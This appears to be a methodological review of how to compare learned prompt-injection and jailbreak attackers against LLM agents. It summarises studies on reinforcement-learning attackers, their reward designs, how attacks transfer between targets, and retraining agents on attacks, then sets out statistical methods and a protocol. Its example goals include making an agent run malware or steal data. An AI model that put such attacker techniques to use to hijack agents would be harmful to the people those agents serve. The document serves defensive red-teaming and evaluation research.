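Meta-SecAlign 70B is Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist template injections. That training removed most of the risk measured with the template but almost none of the risk measured with the search, although it raised the search's typical number of queries from 14 to 37.

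The template failed on every pair with GPT-5 Mini, both without a defence and with each of the seven defences the researchers added, so its results can't show which defences help. The search's success rate on the same eight versions ranged from 47% to 81%.

The search achieved its 91-point lead on Meta-SecAlign without updating any weights, using a capable model with feedback and 800 queries. If a learned attacker had produced the same two numbers, they would have looked like strong evidence for training, so anyone testing a learned attacker could misread a similar lead.

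*The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't show whether training beats search, because the researchers used reinforcement learning on four defences and evolutionary search on the other eight. Their learned attacker revised each text over five rounds, reading the target's response and a score each time. GRPO then compared 32 of these sessions to update the weights. The researchers ran two automated attacks on only one defence, where reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and gradient search 96%.

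### A crowd of people against one search

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the evolutionary search attacked the same target. At least one participant succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison sets the best result from a crowd against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that the search might have done much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

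The share of human submissions that succeeded is even harder to compare with an automated attack's success rate. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without a defence and 43.7% worked with Spotlighting. The defence probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. Participants scored more points for shorter texts, so anyone who found a working text had a reason to submit trimmed versions of it, and each version that worked counted as another success.

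### Old templates and new ones

In its January 2025 hijacking study, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) reported that its red teamers' best new attack on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the strongest known attack by 70 points. The red teamers did this without training an attacker, and the gap is about twice AutoInject's largest lead over the best template.

The term "hand-written template" therefore covers more than one baseline. An old template written for another model and a new one written by experts for the target model can differ more in attack success than a template and a learned attacker do.

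Public collections of attacks can make the human baseline even weaker. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions, announced the release of 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen-3-VL-235B, an open model. It considers them safe to publish because they didn't work on any closed model. Anyone using them as the human baseline against a closed model would start with attacks already known to fail there. They also can't be used to measure how often attacks transfer between models, because Gray Swan selected them for not transferring.

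Learned attackers go out of date too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks written by GPT-Red. After that training, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in an internal copy of the late-2025 competition, even though it could query the model and revise its attacks. A new hand-written attack would have an advantage over GPT-Red on this target, because GPT-5.6 had never trained against it. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks in the competition's dataset, although the judge wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written those attacks for earlier models, so the result is weak evidence about what people could do against GPT-5.6 now.

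### Holding out goals and environments

An attacker may score well on its training goals by using wording that works only for those goals. Researchers check for this by testing on held-out data, but some features of the training data can still appear in the test data.

AgentDojo's office suite, for example, combines 40 user tasks with 6 attacker goals to make 240 cases. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of them, each goal will still appear in about 32 training cases, so the attacker can learn a separate wording for every goal in the test. This split tests whether an attack still works when paired with a different user task. To test whether the attacker can handle a new goal, the researcher has to hold out every case with that goal.

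A researcher can also hold out whole environments. The attacks that CAISI's red teamers developed in the office suite still worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which have different tools and user tasks. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the victim's system to write an attack like this.

*PISmith* trained its learned attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it on 13 datasets, 12 of them new to the attacker. The new tasks included searching retrieved documents and summarizing long reports. The paper reports higher success rates for its attacker than for all seven baselines.

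An attacker can score lower on held-out goals because those goals are harder, even if it hasn't overfitted. In CAISI's study, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average over five goals, but the rate varied widely between goals. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked, while stealing a large amount of data rarely did. A researcher can check whether the held-out goals are harder by running an untuned template on both sets. If the template's score drops by a similar proportion, the new goals are probably harder for any attacker.

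### Holding out the target

Wen and colleagues also tested each separately trained RL-Hammer attacker on the other attackers' targets. In the table below, rows show the training target and columns show the test target.

| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (InjecAgent's template) | 3% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
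| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

On average, the attackers succeeded 84% of the time against the target they had trained on and 19% against the other four. The template averaged about 2%. Training therefore also helped against new targets, but how much it helped varied widely. No attacker trained on another model in this table got above 1% on GPT-5.

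Transfer also sometimes worked in only one direction. The attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, while the attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-5. Gray Swan describes a similar pattern in its competition, where attacks that worked on strong models transferred better than those that worked on weak ones. Model strength can't fully explain this, though, because the GPT-5 attacker succeeded only 6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

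### Tuning the template on the same data

InjecAgent's template wasn't tuned to any of these five models, so the fair comparison is with the 19% that RL-Hammer reached on unfamiliar targets. The 84% should be compared with a stronger baseline, such as a template that someone has adapted to each target, as CAISI's red teamers did for Claude.

The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose a researcher has 20 templates, and each has an independent 10% chance of working on any goal. A template chosen in advance succeeds on 10% of goals. If the researcher tries all 20 on each test goal and keeps whichever works, the success rate is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The extra 78 points come from access to the test goals. An attacker that trains on the test goals has the same access, so it should be compared with the best template for each goal, found using the same number of queries. If the attacker trained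 on other goals, the researcher should choose or write the template using those goals and keep it fixed during testing.

*PISmith* meets this standard for some of its baselines. The two other learned attackers, RL-Hammer and one trained with ordinary GRPO, started from the same model and used the same training data as PISmith, so comparing the three is a good test of the training methods. PAIR and TAP had no training data but could optimise their attacks on each test case, while the fixed templates had neither advantage. PISmith's lead over the templates therefore includes the benefit of earlier attempts against the target, which a person writing a template could also have made.

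### Why training settles on one attack

The narrowing that Tava measured can start early against a strong defence. The attacker may find only a few successful texts at first, and as training makes its outputs more like those, it becomes less likely to find others. *PISmith* calls this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how unpredictable the attacker's choice of each next word is.

PISmith changes GRPO in two ways to prevent the collapse. It adds a reward for entropy, which applies only when entropy falls below a set level and is largest when successes are rare. It also gives successful attacks extra weight when most of the group fails. If r̄ is the average reward and τ is a threshold, then below the threshold it multiplies the advantage of each success by

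$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

For example, with γ_max = 5 and a threshold of 50%, a single success in a group of eight would count four times as much as in ordinary GRPO. As successes become common, the multiplier falls to 1 and the entropy reward shrinks to a small base value.

These changes help the attacker keep searching until it finds a method that works, but they give it much less reason to look for another afterwards.

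### New wording for the same method

Rewarding variety directly may not solve this, because the attacker can earn the reward with superficial changes. Wen and colleagues tried four variety rewards on RL-Hammer, based on either the words or the overall meaning of the attacks. Measured variety went up, but often the attacker had only changed capital letters or put irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

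Rewards like these fail because they compare whole texts. If an attacker adds 50 random words to each of its 50-word attacks, the share of text that any two have in common falls by roughly half, although the part that fools the agent hasn't changed. Two attacks with different goals, one involving a bank transfer and the other a calendar, may also have few words in common even if they disguise those goals in exactly the same way.

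He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tried to measure the method instead of the wording:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, without the details of the particular task.
2. A program converts these descriptions to vectors and finds up to 32 recurring components, which it can combine to reconstruct them.
3. When a new attack arrives, the program picks out the components that best match it.
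4. Another language model rates how completely those components explain the new attack. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score (ES).

Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success}\times(1-\text{ES})$$

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with a familiar method might have an ES of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while one with a new method might earn 0.9. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the attacker can't profit from nonsense that merely looks new. The program rebuilds its list of components every 25 training steps, which stops the attacker from finding one new method and collecting the reward for it indefinitely.

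He and colleagues also used the score to measure how well each attacker's collection of successful attacks explained ChatInject, a set of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted downwards after the first 50 steps.

The downward drift exposes a weakness in the measure, because each collection contained all the earlier attacks and so couldn't have contained fewer methods. He and colleagues suggest that repeated methods may have dominated the list of components, leaving less room for rare ones. They also haven't checked the language model's ratings against human judgments, and PIPETTE-Red had trained on ratings from the same procedure.

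### Retraining agents on the attacks

A developer can train the next version of an agent on successful attacks so that it resists them. He et al. tested whether an attacker with a higher success rate leads to a more robust agent. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 successful texts in about 16,000 attempts, while RL-Hammer collected 4,282 in about 32,000.

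They then retrained the agent on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal. They then attacked the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo pairs with ChatInject, TAP and an evolutionary search. The table gives the number of pairs broken by whichever attack broke the most.

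| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The 40 pairs are a hard test because He and colleagues chose pairs on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B. The test tasks were new to the agents but partly familiar, because AgentDyn and AgentDojo share tools for email, banking and files, and some of their attacker goals are similar.

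In the top row, the agent retrained on PISmith's attacks did worse by 8 pairs out of 40, or 20 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1 to +41 points, so chance could explain it. Both agents faced the same pairs, which could make the comparison more precise. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if every pair that broke the RL-Hammer agent also broke the PISmith agent, and about 20% of the time if no pair broke both. He and colleagues don't report which pairs each agent failed on. Repeating the training could also change the result, and none of these figures include that uncertainty.

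Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. That adds little evidence, because the other three differences are only one or two pairs each, and four coin flips produce at least three heads 31% of the time. The experiment gives no sign that doubling the attacker's success rate made the agent safer, but it also isn't strong evidence that PISmith's attacks were worse training data than RL-Hammer's.

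Comparing PISmith with PIPETTE-Red gives better evidence that variety matters. Their success rates on Qwen3-4B were almost equal, at 68.75% and 70.54%, but after reinforcement learning PISmith's agent failed on 19 pairs and PIPETTE-Red's on 8. The same rough calculation gives an interval of about 8 to 47 points for this difference. PIPETTE-Red's agents also did best in the other three rows. However, training used 12 pairs per step for PIPETTE-Red and four for PISmith, so the two collections may differ in more than the variety of their methods.

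### Learning attackers as training partners

*GPT-Red* compares trained and untrained attackers as sources of training data. OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5-series model separately against three kinds of attacker: prompted models with frozen weights, frozen models that could query the target and revise their attacks, and an attacker that kept learning as the target did. It then tested the resulting targets on held-out attempts to override a developer's instructions. The target trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

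This is probably because a learning attacker keeps producing useful examples. Its success rate dropped whenever the target learned to resist a method, then recovered as the attacker found another. A frozen attacker keeps using the same range of attacks after the target has learned to resist most of them. Letting the frozen attacker query the target did not close the gap.

The benefit depended on what the attacker trained against. When OpenAI trained the attacker against a fixed target, it became good mainly at attacking that target, did worse on others, and was more likely to settle on a few methods. Early runs in which the attacker and a single target both learned often narrowed in the same way. OpenAI gives no numbers for these results.

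Adding targets with different strengths made the attacks more varied. In one run, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed targets, and the attacks it found for one target often failed on the others. OpenAI interprets this as evidence that the attacker had learned to look for each target's weaknesses. The result shows that the attacks differed between targets, but the attacker could still have used a single method on each one.

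### Success rate and usefulness

Suppose one attacker succeeds on 90 of 100 goals with a single method, and another succeeds on 60 with four methods that each account for 15. The first attacker is better for showing that a defence has failed, but it may be worse for repairing the defence, because a developer who trains the model to resist everything the attacker found will have fixed one weakness instead of four. RL-Hammer is like the first attacker when it converges on a fixed wrapper that works on nearly every goal.

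Conversely, an attacker that searches for varied methods may find a dozen without showing that one of them works almost every time, which is what a developer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know.

Retraining an agent on attacks and then attacking it again measures the attacks' usefulness more directly than a variety score does, but the result depends on the retraining method. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent with reinforcement learning but the slightly stronger one with supervised fine-tuning. An agent can also become harder to hijack because it completes fewer tasks of any kind. With no attack present, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks before retraining and about 16% after supervised fine-tuning on either RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. Its low hijacking rates after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect a general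 failure to finish tasks.

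## A protocol for the comparison

Researchers should settle on a claim before they choose any controls, because different claims need different experiments.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone can break this target | One confirmed success |
| This target is weaker than another | Several attacks, with equal effort spent adapting them to each target |
| Learning helps | The learned attacker against its frozen control |
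| This attacker is the strongest | The learned attacker against the best template, prompted attacker and search attack available |

### When one working attack is enough

A single working attack proves a vulnerability, so a developer might object that the controls waste queries. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates, because it doesn't depend on measuring anything. If a person has checked that the attack succeeded, the proof holds whether the attack came from a template or from a month of training.

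But the same success doesn't show that learning was needed, because a template or the frozen control might have achieved the same goal. Showing that learning helped requires a comparison in which the control does worse under the same conditions, and showing that it was necessary is harder still. If the frozen control succeeds on its ninetieth attempt and the learned attacker on its third, training reduced the number of attempts, but the attack was possible without it.

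### From the claim to the results

1. Write the claim as a prediction that could turn out wrong. An example is "with 100 target calls per goal, the learned attacker will achieve more held-out goals than its frozen control". Name one budget for the main test, so that nobody can pick the most flattering point on the curve afterwards.
2. Choose the controls that the claim needs. For a claim to be the strongest, these include rivals that use a larger model.
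3. Fix the goals, the exact version of each target, what the attacker can see, the budgets and the judge. Put the plan in writing with a date. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of how models judge flawed and valid items, fixed its planned comparisons before making any calls on its main test set and labelled the others exploratory.
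4. Tune every method on a separate development set, with the same number of target calls for each. Tuning includes choosing the template, the prompted attacker's instructions, the search settings and the version of the learned attacker to keep. Nothing changes after this step.
5. Run all the methods on the same held-out goals during the same period, in mixed order. A provider can update a hosted model without notice, and running one method in March and another in May would confuse that update with a difference between attacks.
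6. Log every attempt, including the attacker's text, the target's full response, the settings, the judge's verdict and any refusal or error. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.
7. Report the share of goals achieved within each number of calls up to the limit, along with the number of calls used in training.

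Stopping at the first success saves money, but if a stricter judge later rejects that success, nobody knows whether the next attempt would have worked. Continuing to the full budget on a random sample of goals would show how much this matters.

*Fair ASR* also reports the average number of target calls per goal, counting the full budget for any goal the attack never achieves. This average can mislead on its own. On HarmBench, TAP looks slightly more efficient than Best-of-N (40.3 calls versus 42.5), even though it achieved fewer goals.

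### Thirty goals against fourteen

Suppose a learned attacker and its frozen control each get 100 calls on the same 200 goals, with these results.

| | Control succeeds | Control fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned attacker succeeds | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Learned attacker fails | 14 | 106 | 120 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The learned attacker achieved 40% of the goals and the control 32%. The 8-point difference comes entirely from the 44 goals on which they disagreed, since (30 − 14)/200 = 0.08.

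Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference. Let b be the number of goals that only the learned attacker achieved, c the number that only the control achieved, and n the total. For results that are either success or failure, the formula becomes approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.22-0.0064}{200}} \approx 0.0327$$

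The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3.27 points, or about 1.6 to 14.4. The data are therefore compatible with a gain too small to matter and with one nearly twice the measured gain.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If the two attackers were equally good, each of the 44 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

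$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{16^2}{44} \approx 5.82$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.016, so equally good attackers would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.6% of the time.

McNemar's test has several versions. The exact version adds up the coin-flip probabilities directly and gives 0.023 here. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.016. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with a 5% threshold. The exact test's false-positive rate never rose above 3.7%, so it was stricter than intended and missed real differences. The mid-p test detected more of them, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. They advise against both the exact version and the formula with a "continuity correction". *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing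 evaluations, uses the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements and the continuity correction for more. The plan should name the version, because the choice can determine whether a result is significant. In one medical study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, the disagreements split 7 to 1, and the p-value was 0.039 by the mid-p test and 0.070 by the exact test.

### Why the pairs matter

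Someone who saw only the rates, 40% and 32%, might analyse them as two independent samples:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{200}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{200}} \approx 0.0478$$

The interval becomes −1.4 to 17.4 points and the p-value about 0.095, so the same experiment now seems inconclusive. This calculation allows for one attacker getting easier goals by chance, but both attackers had the same goals. Miller points out that pairing narrows the interval whenever two systems tend to do well on the same questions. In this example, the correlation between the two attackers' results is 0.53.

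Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare AutoInject with its strongest rivals, but for the ablation they give only a separate interval for each version. Without the feedback model, for example, training raised the number of banking pairs broken on GPT-5-nano from 25 to 36. If the trained attacker broke every pair that the frozen one did and 11 more, the p-value would be about 0.001. If the trained attacker alone broke 30 pairs and the frozen one alone broke 19, it would be about 0.12. The published rates fit both cases. Publishing b and c, the counts of pairs that only one of the two attackers broke, would show which p-value is correct.

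Some disagreements would occur even if a researcher ran the same attacker twice. *Calculation and rejection diverge* reports a test in which the model Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Lists of goals that "only the learned attacker can achieve" are therefore unreliable when they come from a single run.

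### How many goals to use

Miller also gives a formula for planning the number of goals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ_d² is the variance of the difference on a single goal, 0.2136 in the example. Detecting an 8-point gain takes about 262 goals, so an experiment with 200 would miss a true gain of that size roughly three times in ten. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 1,900 goals, far more than HarmBench contains.

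If the claim concerns one-shot ASR, drawing several responses per goal also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the responses per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing combined with averaging can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired analysis. The researcher must average within each goal first, because ten responses to each of 200 goals are not 2,000 independent results.

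### Rates near zero

The usual interval for a single success rate is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails for hard targets. If a template achieves none of 200 goals, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the template could never work. The Wilson interval avoids this. With measured rate p̂ and z = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

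The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0% to 1.9% for no successes in 200 attempts, and 0.3% to 3.6% for two. With two successes, the usual normal approximation gives an impossible lower limit of −0.4%.

The problem also occurs at rates above zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks, whereas Miller recommends the usual formula in general.

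Wilson intervals describe each attack separately, so checking whether they overlap is a poor way to compare two attacks. In the worked example, the intervals overlap (33.5% to 46.9% for the learned attacker and 25.9% to 38.8% for the control), although the paired test finds a difference. *Calculation and rejection diverge* uses Newcombe's interval for paired rates, which combines the Wilson method with pairing. In the worked example, this interval puts the difference at about 1.5 to 14.4 percentage points.

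### Goals that share an environment

McNemar's test assumes that each goal provides separate evidence. Goals in the same simulated bank share tools and data, so an attack that works on one may work on many. Miller's remedy is to add up the differences within each group before calculating the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

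Here d_i is 1 if only the learned attacker achieved goal i, −1 if only the control did, and 0 otherwise. If the 200 goals came from 20 environments with ten goals each, and differences within an environment had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The interval would widen to between −0.8 and 16.8 points and would no longer exclude zero. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for grouping made the standard error three times as large.

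Another method is to resample whole groups at random many times and see how much the result varies. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) does this with 304 groups, each containing every result for one query, because resampling single results would make the interval too narrow.

Neither method works well with very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the grouped formula were also too narrow in small samples. AgentDojo has only four environments. A permutation test that randomly swaps the two attackers' labels for whole environments has 16 possible arrangements, so its two-sided p-value can't go below 0.125. An experiment on AgentDojo can show that an attacker does better in those four environments, but it provides little statistical evidence about other environments.

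### Repeated training runs

Training the attacker again with a different random seed might produce a better or worse one, so the 8-point result supports a claim only about the attacker that was tested. A claim about the training method needs several training runs, each with its own run of the frozen control.

Suppose five training runs lead their controls by 8, 3, 11, 1 and 7 points. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so the standard error is 4/√5, or about 1.8. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. It covers variation between runs on these particular goals. Covering other goals would require resampling both runs and goals.

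Three runs of each method are common but can be too few. With three runs each, the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the runs, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every learned attacker beats every control. With four each, the minimum is about 0.03.

Chen and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test to compare how well AutoInject and RL-Hammer transfer to new tasks. AutoInject had 15 results, from five source tasks with three seeds each, and RL-Hammer had three. AutoInject's 15 results aren't independent, because results from the same source task probably resemble each other. In one experiment, every result was also an average over the same eight pairs of user task and goal. AutoInject's lead on GPT-4o-mini in that experiment, 48.3% to 25.0%, is good evidence about those eight pairs but much weaker evidence about transfer in general.

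### Several targets or attackers

If a learned attacker is no better than its control on any of five targets, the chance that at least one of five independent tests will give a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With 40 tests, it is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* (2026) uses to compare judges, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.016, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.01, while the first three are significant under Holm.

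The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every planned test, including those with disappointing results. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with random mutation on six targets but give p-values for only two, Gemini-2.5-Flash (below 0.0001) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.016). A Bonferroni correction for six tests would lower the threshold to 0.0083, and the Claude result would not be significant. Whether it would be significant under Holm's method depends on the four unreported p-values.

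A claim to beat every rival needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The claim requires every comparison to pass, so extra rivals make a false claim less likely, and the threshold for each comparison can stay at 0.05.

### A sample results table

These numbers are invented. They describe one learned attacker from one training run, tested on one target with 200 independent held-out goals. Training used 40,000 calls to that target. The final columns compare each control with the learned attacker at 100 calls.

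| Attack (invented data) | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | Only learned / only control | Learned attacker's lead (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best template, repeated | 12% | 17% | 21% | 50 / 12 | 19 points (11.7 to 26.3) |
| Six templates in rotation | 12% | 22% | 29% | 40 / 18 | 11 points (3.7 to 18.3) |
| Frozen control | 3% | 13% | 32% | 30 / 14 | 8 points (1.6 to 14.4) |
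| Larger prompted model | 9% | 26% | 43% | 18 / 24 | −3 points (−9.3 to 3.3) |
| Learned attacker | 11% | 27% | 40% | | |

The plan named the frozen control at 100 calls as the main comparison, so that test needs no correction.

| Sentence | Do the results permit it? |
| --- | --- |
| "With 100 calls per goal, this attacker achieved 8 points more than its starting model." | Yes, with the interval beside it |
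| "Learning added 19 points." | No. The 19 points also include the benefit of using a language model |
| "Learning was needed to break this target." | No. The frozen control achieved 32% of the goals |
| "This is the strongest attacker we tested." | No. The larger prompted model scored higher |
| "The larger model and the learned attacker are equally strong." | No. Either could be several points better |
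| "Reinforcement learning improves attackers." | No. The experiment had one training run and one target |
| "Training saves target calls." | Not on these goals. Training alone used 200 calls per goal, twice the test budget |

### Rerunning published attacks

Copying a rival attack's success rate from its original paper would take less work than rerunning the attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely published rates could be reproduced. They built a system in which one AI agent turns a paper into a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the paper alone, in an average of 28 minutes each. They then ran each attack in one setting from its paper, with the same target and, where practical, the same judge.

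The rebuilt attacks scored anywhere from 16 points below the published rates to 20 points above them. These gaps mostly cancelled out, so the rebuilt attacks scored only 0.26 points higher on average, but the average size of the gaps was nearly 6 points. An 8-point lead over a rate copied from another paper could therefore come from small differences in implementation.

The average is also biased slightly upward, because the system made an extra attempt to repair an attack when it scored more than 10 points below its published rate, but not when it scored too high. These repairs cut the average shortfall of the six attacks involved from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the average over all 30 attacks would have been between 1 and 2 points below the published rates.

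Access to the original code made a large difference. On five selected attacks, versions built from the paper alone averaged 66.5% and versions built with the code averaged 86.3%, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. One complex attack, GTA, gained 48.6 points from the code. Papers often leave out details such as how many times to retry, so anyone who rebuilds a rival method from its description, as Chen and colleagues had to do with evolutionary search, should check that it reproduces a published result before using it as a baseline.

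Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten targets, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-5.1 complied with 0% of requests under six attacks, including TAP, but 94% under another. A researcher who had tried only TAP would have called GPT-5.1 safe, so claims about a target should be based on several attacks.

These results can't rank the attacks fairly, because each attack used the budget from its own paper. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their text using the target's responses averaged 71.5% success, and attacks that try independent variations averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% and 50.9%. This might be because GPT-5.1's refusals give an attacker less useful information, but the two groups also differ in budget and in how they disguise the request. As a partial remedy, Fang and colleagues plot success against the number of tokens used.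 In their slides for the ICML 2026 conference, they announce a public leaderboard where researchers can submit new attacks for testing under the same conditions. To support claims about learning, researchers would need to submit each trained attacker together with its frozen control.

### A version for a small budget

A group that can't run the full protocol can still learn a lot from three controls. The first is the best of several templates, chosen on development goals and then repeated up to the full budget. The second is one strong prompted attacker, sampled the same number of times. The third is the frozen control. If the learned attacker started from the strongest model available, as GPT-Red did, the second and third can be the same run.

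With 100 goals and 50 calls per goal, the learned attacker and three controls need at most 20,000 target calls, plus those for training and tuning. If the attackers disagree on about a fifth of the goals, as in the worked example, this design can reliably detect only leads of about 13 points or more. Using 200 goals with 25 calls per goal requires the same number of calls and can detect leads of about 9 points, but it tests less persistent attackers.

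Some of the tuning budget should go to the prompted attacker's instructions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran PAIR with three sets of instructions for its attacker model. After three rounds against Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests, but for 88% of requests, at least one of the three sets succeeded. Trying all three takes three times as many calls, so a fair test would divide the same number of calls among them.

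If there is money for only one control, a study that claims learning helped needs the frozen control. Someone who only wants the most effective attack should instead test the strong prompted model first, since it may make the training unnecessary.
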